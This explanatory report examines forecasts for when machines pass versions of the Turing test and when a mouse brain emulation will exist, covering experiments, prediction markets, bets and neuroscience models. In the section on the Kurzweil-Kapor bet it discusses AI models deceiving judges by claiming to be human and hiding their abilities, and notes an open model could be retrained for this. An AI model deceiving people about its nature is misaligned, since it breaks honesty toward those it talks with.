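It is unclear whether training judges would fix this. In San Diego, knowledge of language models and frequent chatbot use didn't predict accuracy, though they did in Jones and Bergen's earlier public test. The undergraduates outperformed the Prolific recruits, possibly because they could ask about campus life and current slang, but they still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human 69% of the time. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback, any of which could lower the machines' scores.

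### Humanlikeness and intelligence

Turing proposed his game in place of the question whether machines can think, but the San Diego results count against using it as a test of intelligence. Such a test should rank GPT-4o, which can write essays and computer code, above ELIZA, which follows a fixed script, but GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a real human.

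Jones and Bergen accept most of this. They say the test measures how humanlike a witness seems, meaning how well it fits the judge's idea of a human and defies the judge's idea of an AI. In 1950, intelligence was the harder thing to imitate, but machines now do arithmetic and play chess better than people, so judges look for humour, personality and ignorance. They add that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, because a machine has to seem more human than a real person half the time to win half its games.

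Segersven and Henttonen reject the universal reading of the test and argue that it shows whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. Temtsin and colleagues, by contrast, still regard passing as evidence of humanlike intelligence and oppose recent calls to abandon the test. This disagreement about what a pass would mean doesn't affect whether a forecast of when a machine will pass comes true.

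### Versions passed, failed and untried

Several recent experiments have used formats other than two text chats with a stranger. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue, human judges correctly classified about 84% of the conversations between a person and a machine, so they could still usually detect the machine. *Who are you?* (2026) tested whether an AI can imitate one particular person. Interrogators preferred its imitation to one by a human friend in 7 of 10 rounds, which could easily be chance.

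People are easier to fool when they aren't interrogating their conversation partners. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), 786 people worked in small groups by text and then judged whether their teammates were human or AI. They judged AI teammates to be human 52% of the time, compared with 56% for human teammates.

| Version | Result so far |
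|---|---|
| Five minutes, three parties, text, untrained judges | Passed by GPT-4.5 with a persona in two groups of judges |
| The same with 15 minutes | Passed by GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona |
| No time limit, few questions, in Finnish | Passed by ChatGPT 5.2 under a lenient rule, in 36 games |
| No time limit, with Turing's man-and-woman benchmark | Failed by GPT-4-Turbo |
| Spoken dialogue | Judges usually caught the machine |
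| One particular person | Inconclusive after very few rounds |
| Hours of questioning, expert judges, or judges paid for accuracy | Listed by Jones and Bergen as future work |

The largest gap in the testing so far concerns Turing's own benchmark, which is how often interrogators misidentify a man and a woman. Interrogators in Canterbury did so 57% of the time, with a plausible range of 41% to 72%. GPT-4.5's 73% in San Diego is above that whole range, while GPT-5's 59% is above only the 57% estimate. But this comparison applies a benchmark from one set of judges to results from another. To settle the matter, someone would have to run the man-and-woman game and a game with a current model with the same judges. Temtsin and colleagues advise allowing at least 44 minutes for each trial.

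## When people expected a machine to pass, and what they expect of the harder test

Turing expected machines to do well in five-minute games by about 2000, and in a small 2009 survey the median specialist expected a pass in 2040. Language models passed between those dates, in experiments that Jones and Bergen first released in 2025. Scoring the forecasts takes care because the forecasters had different tests in mind.

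### Turing's two dates

Turing was counting on computers with far more memory when he forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. According to *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024), the Manchester computer he helped to program had a main memory of about a thousand units in 1948. He thought the game would need 10⁹, a million times as much.

The forecast came true between 14 and 25 years late, depending on which tests one accepts. Eugene Goostman reached the required figure in 2014, but it posed as a thirteen-year-old, which gave judges a reason to excuse its mistakes. GPT-4 reached it by a much wider margin in Jones and Bergen's public test of 2023, and GPT-4.5 did so in 2025 in the three-party format, which is closer to Turing's own. A commenter in the forum discussion *Large language models pass the Turing test* puts the delay at 25 years.

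Gonçalves reads the imitation game as a thought experiment in support of machines that learn, and he doesn't think anyone needs to count games. He argues that language models have passed because they learn from experience and can seem human to ordinary people. This may be a fair reading of Turing, but it can't be used to score forecasts because it doesn't give a date for the pass.

In 1952, Turing forecast that a machine would take at least 100 years to pass the jury version of the test, which means 2052 or later. He set no exact pass mark for that version. If the San Diego experiments are close enough to count, this forecast was about 27 years too late. His 1950 forecast was too early by about the same amount.

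### The 2009 survey

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and most of the others worked in companies or independent research groups. Seventeen said they were actively doing AI research.

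One of the survey's four milestones was the Turing test, which the question described simply as conversing well enough to be taken for a person. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching this milestone as 2020, 2040 and 2075. The blog post *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010) counted fifteen of the 21 experts as expecting a pass by the 2040s. The peer-reviewed account, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), reports that the experts strongly disagreed about when the milestones would come and in what order.

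It isn't clear which version of the Turing test respondents had in mind when they predicted a date. When some respondents asked, the interviewers encouraged them to think of a one-hour test, because chatbots might exploit the weaknesses of a five-minute one. The others may have assumed a shorter test or a much longer one.

For a short test, the median forecast of 2040 was about 15 years too late, though the actual year, 2025, falls within the forecast interval of 2020 to 2075. AI Impacts had warned that people who attend an AGI conference are probably more optimistic about AI than most, but these attendees were not optimistic enough about this milestone. For a one-hour test, the nearest evidence is ChatGPT 5.2's pass in Finnish, but those judges asked so few questions that the result is weak evidence that a machine has passed the test the interviewers described.

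The respondents' dates have proved more accurate than their views on the effect of money. When asked to imagine $100 billion in funding (or $1 billion on some questionnaires, because of a typo), they changed their forecasts by only a few years. Several thought that so much money would slow research. The models that eventually passed came from companies that could spend billions on computing.

### Kurzweil against Kapor

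Kurzweil bet in 2002 that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029, and Kapor bet that none would. The nonprofit Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the proceeds go to a charity the winner chooses.

Kurzweil's argument relied on the exponential growth of computing power and on brain scanning. He expected researchers to scan the brain in ever finer detail, work out its methods and copy them in software. The resulting machine could then read through what people have written. He thus thought the conversational machine would depend on much of the same work as an emulation.

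Kapor answered that people learn mainly through their bodies, senses and feelings, and that much of what they learn this way is never written down. A machine that had only read about human life would lack this knowledge, and a clever judge could expose the machine by asking about it. A trader on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on the date of a high-quality test, says Kapor's essay is about how hard it is to imitate a person precisely, which takes more than intelligence.

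Kurzweil's date now looks reasonable, but the way he expected machines to get there doesn't, because language models learned from text without anyone first working out how the brain does it. Kapor's argument has lost some of its force for the same reason. In San Diego, questions about human experiences did little to expose the machine. Some evidence still supports him, such as the language model that couldn't talk convincingly to rock climbers about fear. A judge with two hours has far more time to find gaps like this than one with five minutes.

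The bet's rules also require human judges whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, and Kurzweil counts using an external computer as enhancement. A judge therefore couldn't run the transcripts through software like the classifier that Zhao and colleagues used on GPT-5's answers. The rule probably seemed harmless in 2002, but read strictly, it might exclude people who rely on a chatbot at work, which could make judges hard to find by 2029.

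Forecasting was easier closer to the event. On Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, the combined forecast of 791 people was 60%. If "silver" means the Loebner medal's standard of fooling half the judges, GPT-4.5 met it in 2025, at least in five-minute games.

| Forecast | Version of the test | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Five minutes, average interrogator right at most 70% of the time | About 2000 | Came true 14 to 25 years late |
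| Turing, 1952 | Jury, with no stated length or pass mark | 2052 or later | Too late, if short three-party tests count |
| Survey median, 2009 | Passing as human in conversation, for an hour if respondents asked | 2040 | Too late for short tests, open for a searching one-hour test |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | Two hours with each witness, under the bet's rules | By the end of 2029 | Open |
| Kapor, 2002 | The same | Not by the end of 2029 | Open |

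### The harder test on Metaculus

In Metaculus's question about a "long, informed, adversarial" test, the AI has to converse with the judges for at least two hours without a break. The judges and human witnesses all need expert knowledge of current AI and the ways it fails, and must try in good faith to defeat the machine. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses.

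This pass mark is surprisingly low. If there are five human witnesses, the machine only needs half of the judges to rank it above at least one human. Judges who couldn't tell the six apart would rank the machine last about one time in six, but it would still pass if half of the judges ranked it last, three times the share expected by chance. The test is hard because the conversations are long and the judges are experts.

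In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was December 2028. It had moved to April 2029 by September, according to Barnett's page, and to May 2029 by October.

| Date of forecast | 25% date | Median | 75% date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | May 2026 | December 2028 | August 2033 | 171 |
| September 2025 | September 2026 | April 2029 | December 2033 | 174 |
| October 2025 | November 2026 | May 2029 | October 2033 | 175 |

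The October figure is now a year old, so it takes no account of the Finnish test or of any model released since.

The median moved five months later during eight months in which language models improved and Jones and Bergen released their GPT-4.5 results, but a median can move later simply because time passes. Suppose that in February the forecasters saw a 10% chance of a pass by October. When October arrived without one, they had to divide that 10% among later dates. The new median is the date that splits the remaining 90% in half, which was the 55% date on the old forecast (10 + 45 = 55).

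The February forecast shows roughly how much later that is. Its 75% date was about 56 months after its 50% date, or a little over two months per percentage point. Its 25% date was about 30 months before the 50% date, or a little over one month per point. Moving from the 50% date to the 55% date would therefore add about 6 to 11 months. The actual shift was only five months, so forecasters may have become slightly more optimistic about the models even though their date moved later. Their expected wait fell a little, from about 46 months to about 43.

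The 10% is an assumption, and other things could have contributed. Not all volunteers on a platform update their forecasts when news arrives. Some may also have become more confident that machines could pass but started to doubt that anyone would organise the test.

### The odds on the bet

In October 2025, 525 forecasters on Barnett's Metaculus question gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass under the rules of the Kurzweil-Kapor bet before 2030. Manifold's traders were much less sure. A small market there, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, was at 60% in July 2025. In November 2025 the main market was at 52% and a second market on the same bet was at 55%, according to a list of related markets on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. By June 2026 the main market had 985 traders and was at 54%, according to its creator's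 list, *Markets by Daniel Reeves*.

Part of the gap may come from how Manifold works. Someone who trusted the 85% figure could have bought shares at 54% in June 2026 and expected a gain of about 57% by the end of 2029, or roughly 14% a year, in play money. An active trader may hope to do better on questions that close within a month. Few people find it worthwhile to correct prices on distant events, so those prices can stay wrong for a long time.

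Metaculus's 85% for the bet also seems high compared with its forecast for the adversarial test. That forecast has a median of May 2029 and a 75% date of October 2033, which implies a chance of about 55% that a machine passes by the end of 2029. This is close to Manifold's odds on the bet and 30 points below Metaculus's. Forecasters could defend some difference, because the bet doesn't require expert judges and allows more than one attempt. But the bet is harder in other ways, since the computer has to match or beat two of three people in the median ranking, whereas the adversarial test only requires half the judges to place it above one person in five. A gap of 30 points seems large, and it may partly reflect the different crowds the two questions attracted.

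Manifold's market on the date of a high-quality test is harder still to interpret. Its headline date was 2031 in the April 2025 version, 2032 in the December version and 2046 by May 2026. It is a mean rather than a median. When it stood at 2031, one trader worked out that the market implied a 62% chance of a pass by the end of 2029, so the median was at least two years earlier than the headline. Traders also treat 2049, the last year on offer, as "2049 or later".

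Even so, 2046 is hard to believe. If there is a 54% chance of a pass by the end of 2029, and all the remaining 46% goes to 2050, the mean is still only about 2039:

0.54 × 2029 + 0.46 × 2050 ≈ 2039.

Either the traders think a high-quality test is far harder to pass than the bet's test, even though the market's description gives the bet as a model for one, or the price no longer matched what most of them believed.

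### Being able to pass and being shown to pass

All these forecasts depend on two things: a machine has to be able to pass, and someone has to show that it can. Leaving aside lucky passes, the chance that Kurzweil wins is

P(able by 2029) × P(shown, if able).

Suppose that users of both platforms see a 90% chance that a machine will be able to pass. If Metaculus's forecasters are 94% sure that such a machine would be shown to pass, they arrive at 85%. If Manifold's traders are only 60% sure, they arrive at 54%. The two groups could therefore agree about the technology and still give different odds. The odds alone don't show whether they disagree about the technology or about whether an able machine would be shown to pass.

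A capable machine could fail to win the bet because nobody enters it, because it refuses to take part, or through bad luck, since there are only three judges.

Traders commenting on Manifold's market worry mostly that nobody will enter an AI in the test or that developers will refuse to build one that lies well enough. One says that no tests seem to be planned and that building an AI that deceptive probably wouldn't be easy or wise. Another is certain that nobody will ever train a model to lie as much as the test requires, and concludes that Kurzweil should lose under a literal reading of the rules.

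Some experts in the 2009 survey had already seen this difficulty. One thought Nobel-quality science might be easier for a machine than the Turing test, because it would have to hide its mental superiority to pass the test. Another said the machine would have to fake irrationality, imperfection and emotion. Goertzel and colleagues add that there is no compelling reason to spend time and money developing this ability in a computer.

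So far, hiding those strengths has taken little effort. GPT-4.5 needed only a written prompt, ChatGPT 5.2 wrote most of its own, and neither model's developer had to build a special impostor. Keeping up the act for two hours with expert judges would be much harder, and companies may make future models less likely to claim to be human. But Meta lets people download LLaMa-3.1-405B and retrain it, so others could prepare a model for the test whatever any one company's policy is, and the claim that nobody ever will is too strong.

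Organising the test may be the bigger obstacle, at least before 2029. Under the bet's rules, Kurzweil, another committee member or the Long Now Foundation may call a session and choose the computer. Each session has at least three trials, with 24 hours of interviews in each. If Kurzweil or another committee member calls a session early, that person has to raise the money, and the foundation needn't hold more than two sessions before the final one. The rules do provide for a final session in 2029, so the bet should eventually get its test. Metaculus's question on the adversarial test doesn't oblige any organisation to run it, so a machine could be good enough for years before anyone published the result that the question requires.

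Something similar happened to a smaller forecast, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, which resolved as "Ambiguous". The contest last ran in 2019, before language models could fool half the judges.

Kurzweil could also win without a test. Some traders think Kapor might concede if he became convinced that machines could pass, and others think Kurzweil might concede because no suitable machine exists. The small Manifold market pays out only when the foundation announces a winner, so its odds should include the chance of a concession. The two men can also agree to change rules they find unfair or impossible to carry out.

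### Why dates for general AI can't replace Turing test dates

Forecasts for human-level AI are much easier to find than forecasts for the Turing test, but the two aren't interchangeable. Some of the best-known forecasts for human-level AI include a Turing test in their definition, along with other requirements. A machine can't meet all the requirements before it passes the test, so a forecaster's median date for the whole list can't be earlier than their median for the test, and it could be decades later.

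In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a single AI system would be able to reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports a median of 2060 among 32 to 34 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Their median 90% interval ran from 2035 to 2120. The 23 or 24 experts who answered gave a median of 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2097.

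These answers imply that the median superforecaster gave at least a 50% chance of a pass by 2060, but they don't show whether that person's date for the test alone was 2030 or 2059. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament closed on 31 October 2022.

Metaculus has two general-AI questions with the same problem. Its question on "weakly general" AI has four criteria, including a test equivalent to the Loebner silver medal. The forum post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rates this as the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people would be trying to make the machine fail. According to the Longterm Wiki, the more demanding question requires general robotic abilities and a two-hour adversarial test in which participants can exchange images and audio. A machine that passed every text-only test could still fail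 to meet these requirements if it couldn't control a robot.

The medians on these questions have also moved differently from the median for the adversarial test. In June 2026 the Metaculus medians were June 2028 for weakly general AI and February 2033 for general AI. Later that year they were September 2027 and November 2030. Forecasters could have made these revisions because of progress in robotics or on any of the other criteria, so anyone using these medians as a substitute could wrongly conclude that the adversarial test had also come closer by one or two years.

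The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI as the ability to pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts, instead of using the list of criteria. Hadshar gives their figures as 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, which puts the median between 2030 and 2050. These are forecasts of a Turing test, though a harder one than Metaculus's. Samotsvety admitted that the definition was an imperfect measure of AGI, because judges might still be able to unmask an AI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* added that an AI might also pass and have little economic effect, perhaps because of regulation or because it cost more than human labour.

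## What counts as a working model of a mouse brain, and what exists

Any date for a mouse brain emulation also depends on what counts as one, which the field hasn't settled. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the main problems facing brain emulation. People who announce or predict a "simulated mouse brain" may mean anything from a copy of one particular mouse's brain to a program with as many simulated neurons as a mouse has.

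### Four definitions of success

The most demanding definition requires a model to behave indistinguishably from the particular animal it copies. Sandberg and Bostrom call such a model an individual emulation. It keeps most of the original's memories and skills, and people who knew the animal should be able to recognise it. This definition is meaningful for mice because even genetically identical ones differ consistently in how anxious, exploratory and sociable they are.

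Suppose researchers film twenty mice in several mazes, scan the brain of one and run the emulation through the same mazes. If observers match the emulation to the right mouse much more often than one time in twenty, the emulation has captured something of that individual. The researchers would have to collect all their evidence about the original mouse before the scan, because the scan destroys its brain.

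An easier target is a model that behaves like mice in general. It would have to forage, build nests, find its way around and learn to avoid places where it had been hurt, but it wouldn't need to match any particular mouse. Sandberg and Bostrom call this a species-generic emulation and require it to show the full range of typical behaviour, including the capacity to learn.

Neuroscientists more often test a model against recorded neural activity. They fit the model to part of a recording from neurons in a living animal and check how well it predicts the rest. Sandberg and Bostrom's closest criterion to this is looser, since their "functional" emulation only has to produce some typical kinds of brain activity, such as those of sleep and waking.

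The least demanding definition of a working mouse brain model requires only as many neurons as a mouse brain has, about 70 million. It leaves out which neurons connect to which, how strongly, and how each responds to its inputs. A programmer could meet this definition by connecting 70 million identical model neurons at random, but the result wouldn't sleep, find food or reproduce any recording of a mouse's brain activity. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that about 20 graphics processors could run a mouse-sized model made of the simplest neurons.

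In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a much larger simulation, with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the real number of synapses. The scan is far too coarse to show single cells, and the simulation did not reproduce that person's brain. It covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed, so it took roughly ten hours.

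Matching a mouse's brain activity is also different from matching its behaviour. A model may predict recorded activity without being able to produce any behaviour, and a simple set of rules may move a virtual animal convincingly without simulating realistic brain activity. Different settings of the neurons and synapses can produce much the same activity, so a good match doesn't prove that a model works as the brain does. Experiments that interfere with the brain are more informative. If silencing a group of neurons stops a real mouse from grooming, silencing the same group in the model should have the same effect.

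### How much detail a model needs

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala presented at their 2007 workshop.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing, without any neurons |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Individual neurons that fire, and synapses whose state changes |
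| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in the parts of each neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes |
| 8 and 9 | The states and positions of protein complexes |
| 10 | Single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Models further down the table need more computing power and more measurements, but less theory. At level 2, a modeller has to know what each region computes. At level 10, the physics is familiar, but there are far too many molecules to measure.

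An emulation can stop at a given level only if finer details don't affect the larger pattern, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. For example, a program can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits and ignoring the exact electric currents, because small variations in current don't change the bits. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation because small eddies alter large ones. If the brain resembled a turbulent fluid at every practical level, whole-brain emulation would be infeasible.

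Nobody knows where the brain's cut-off lies, or whether it has one. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, which suggests that averaging over groups of neurons would lose something important. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two hoped a less detailed model would do, and two thought elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. These were educated guesses, since nobody had emulated a brain at any level.

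Zanichelli and colleagues consider it a strictly empirical question which details a model needs to behave correctly. They propose answering it in small animals by measuring the wiring, activity and molecules of the same individuals. The necessary details might include hormones, glia (non-neuronal cells), and gap junctions, which pass current directly between neurons. The answer for a worm might not hold for a mouse, because many of a worm's neurons use graded signals, while a mouse's neurons fire all-or-nothing spikes.

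### The worm

The famous 1986 wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* was incomplete. Biologists assembled it from parts of five animals, including a larva and a male. Later maps showed that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls. As its developers described it in 2018, the neurons sent commands to the body but received no sensory feedback from it. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, adds this feedback. It represents 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in fine detail and makes a virtual worm zigzag towards a chemical.

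BAAIWorm's developers checked five of the simulated neurons against electrical recordings from real ones. Correlations between neurons in the model also closely matched those in living worms, but this is weaker evidence because the developers had chosen the synapses' properties to reproduce such activity. The model leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and nearly all of its other behaviour, including learning.

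Wiring alone hasn't been enough, partly because neurons in the worm also communicate outside their synapses. Researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the response in others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act at a distance, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them.

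Schons argues that the worm, which critics often cite as proof that brain emulation doesn't work, is unusually hard to record. It twists as it crawls, its head can swing nearly twice its own width in a second, and the best recordings cover only about half of its neurons. A larger animal, such as a fly or a fish larva, may well be emulated first for this reason. The argument is less encouraging for the mouse, because the largest mouse recordings cover only about one million of 70 million neurons.

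### The 2024 fruit fly model

The best evidence that a connectome can supply much of what a working brain model needs comes from a model of the adult fruit fly's brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. It includes about 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses from a nearly complete map. Each neuron is a simple level 4 unit whose voltage rises or falls as signals arrive, then decays towards its resting value. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron spikes.

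The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

w(i,j) = s(i) × n(i,j) × W,

where n(i,j) is the number of synapses on the map, and s(i) is +1 or −1 depending on whether neuron i probably excites or inhibits its targets. W is a single constant for the whole brain. If one neuron excites a target through ten synapses and another inhibits it through four, a spike from each pushes the target up by a net 6W.

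The researchers had to fit only one number, W. They set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, its feeding organ, reached about 80% of its maximum rate. They then compared the model's predictions with experiments on real flies that included recording neurons, silencing them and switching them on with light. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that 91% of 164 predictions were correct. Because the model had only one adjustable number for 50 million synapses, most of that success must have come from the wiring.

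Most of these tests were of two well-studied circuits, one for feeding and one for grooming the antennae. Neurons in the model are silent until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active. The model has no gap junctions, hunger or learning, and it can't fly or court. It also has no body, so "feeding" in these tests meant that the right motor neuron fired.

### The embodied fly of 2026

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported the company's claim that it had connected an emulation of more than 125,000 neurons to the virtual body. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

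Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team, which includes Shiu, describes combining existing parts. The brain is the 2024 model, and the body is NeuroMechFly, a published physics simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae, activate sensory neurons in the brain model. The software then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and turns their activity into instructions such as "turn left" or "groom".

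Controllers in the body model, trained in advance to imitate real flies, carry out these instructions. A real fly has over 1,000 such command neurons, and they work in groups. Eon's team used only a few and chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. The video prominently shows the visual system's activity, but that activity had little influence on what the simulated fly did, and the team called it "decorative".

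Outside experts rejected the claim of an upload. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that the brain model doesn't coordinate the legs. In a real fly, that is largely done by the nerve cord, which Eon didn't simulate. A short script ("if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward") would have produced much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in balance and gait can turn even badly timed signals into plausible steps. The foundation promotes brain emulation, so it had no reason to dismiss real progress. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

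Two weeks after Eon's announcement, neuroscientists including Brunton and Abe showed that a network based on the worm's connectome could make a virtual fly walk, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain instructions for walking on six of them. The walking came from the training that linked the network to the body. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* for the journal *eLife* read it as a rebuttal of Eon. Eon set its links by hand instead of training them, but in both cases lifelike movement is poor evidence that the brain model is right.

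Andregg has defended the word "upload" by saying that there are different levels of it. That is reasonable, and Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria are also graded. But as Preserving Hope notes, the 2024 model was already a partial upload on a graded scale. Eon's brain component is essentially the same model. A useful next experiment would be to scramble the connectome and see which of the virtual fly's behaviours remain. Researchers have done something similar with a separate model of the fly's visual system and found that its performance depended heavily on the correct wiring.

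One missing piece, the connection between the nervous system and the body, may soon be easier to add. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system that includes these connections. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, local circuits appear to control much of the fly's behavior. This makes it harder to defend treating the body as something the brain merely steers.

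### Mouse cortex

The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain by volume. The MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons there in a living mouse, over nearly 19 hours in total, and then imaged the same tissue with electron microscopes. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses that software has identified, but by January 2025 people had checked and corrected only about 1,700 of the neurons' long output fibres. The data set can't be run as a simulation, but modellers can use the wiring to build a model and the recordings to test it.

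Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films, and it learned to predict how individual neurons would respond to new films. The network's core also transferred to other mice after the researchers retrained the parts around it. Because the network matches recorded activity without using a wiring diagram, it is a simulation of visual cortex rather than an emulation.

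The Allen Institute took the opposite approach in 2020 and built a model of a column of visual cortex from biological parts. It has 230,000 neurons, of which about 52,000 are modeled in detail and the rest are simpler ones that surround them. The institute simulated the model's response to moving stripes and compared its firing rates and direction preferences with recordings from mice. Other experiments later confirmed some of its predictions about wiring. In 2023, however, researchers found that it didn't reproduce another measure of activity, the pattern of currents across the layers of the cortex, until they adjusted its connections and added feedback from other areas.

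In November 2025 the institute and Japanese collaborators announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. It had about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. That is the right size for the cortex, which has only about 13% of the mouse's neurons. Most of the mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum. Nobody had mapped the synapses of an entire mouse cortex, so the team inferred most of the wiring from sparser data. The simulation mainly showed that a computer could run a model this large and detailed. It had no body, and it didn't show that the simulated cortex could do what a mouse's cortex does.

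None of these models tries to reproduce a particular animal. The table compares five of them on the other definitions.

| Model | Share of the animal's neurons | Recorded activity | Species-typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm, 2024 | 45% | Partly matched, after fitting | Movement towards a chemical |
| Fly brain, 2024 | About 90% of the brain | Partly matched in two circuits | Motor signals for feeding and grooming |
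| Eon's embodied fly, 2026 | About 90% of the brain | Not tested by the demonstration | A handful of actions, with the movements supplied by the body model |
| Mouse visual column, 2020 | 0.3% | Partly matched for moving stripes | None |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 13% | Not the main aim | None |

### Markram's ten years

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, said in a TED talk that he could build a human brain within ten years. His project was then building detailed models of rat cortex.

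The European Union later backed a much larger effort, the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested against its direction and management in 2014, and Markram lost his place in its leadership the following year. The project produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared research platform called EBRAINS and computers with brain-inspired chips. It also helped develop models of individual epilepsy patients' brains for planning surgery. These models represent whole brain regions, a level near the top of Sandberg and Bostrom's table. The project did not produce a working model of a human or mouse brain.

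Blue Brain's most significant recent model, from 2024, covers 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex. It has 4.2 million neurons, or one for every 20,000 in a human brain. The team had no connectome to copy, so it placed realistic neuron shapes in a virtual volume, connected them where their branches came close, and pruned the connections to match measured densities. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that a brain built this way is realistic only statistically. Some of the team's tests also simulated whisker movements, even though the model represents cortex outside the area that handles the whiskers.

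The Fudan simulation has enough neurons to meet Markram's promise, though it came five years after his deadline, and it can't talk, which he had said his model would do.

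## What surveys and forecasters say about the date of a mouse brain emulation

Markram was predicting the success of his own project. The best source for the views of neuroscientists with no such project is the survey that Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues ran between August and October 2024 and published in *PLOS One* in June 2025. It seems to be the only large survey in which neuroscientists have given a date for a mouse brain emulation.

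### The 2024 survey

The researchers emailed two groups. The first had published on engrams (the physical traces of memories in the brain) or closely related subjects. Of 273 people with working addresses, 33 replied (12.1%). The second had abstracts in the 2022 to 2024 programmes of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Of 3,830 people, 279 replied (7.3%), for a total of 312 replies across both groups.

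The questionnaire took about 20 minutes. Memory researchers received $75 for completing it, and the conference group received $20. A tenth of the conference group were initially offered no payment, but far fewer of them replied.

The questionnaire defined a whole-brain emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that its behaviour would be "indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based". This is the most demanding definition of a successful mouse brain emulation, and a generic digital mouse wouldn't meet it.

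Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, one mouse and one human. The table shows the median answers.

| Animal | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These years are approximate because respondents had to round to a fixed list of options: every ten years from 2025 to 2095, then 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". An answer of 2065 therefore means roughly 2060 to 2070, and 2125 means about 2110 to 2137. Someone who expected a human emulation in 2500 had to choose between 2200 and "Never".

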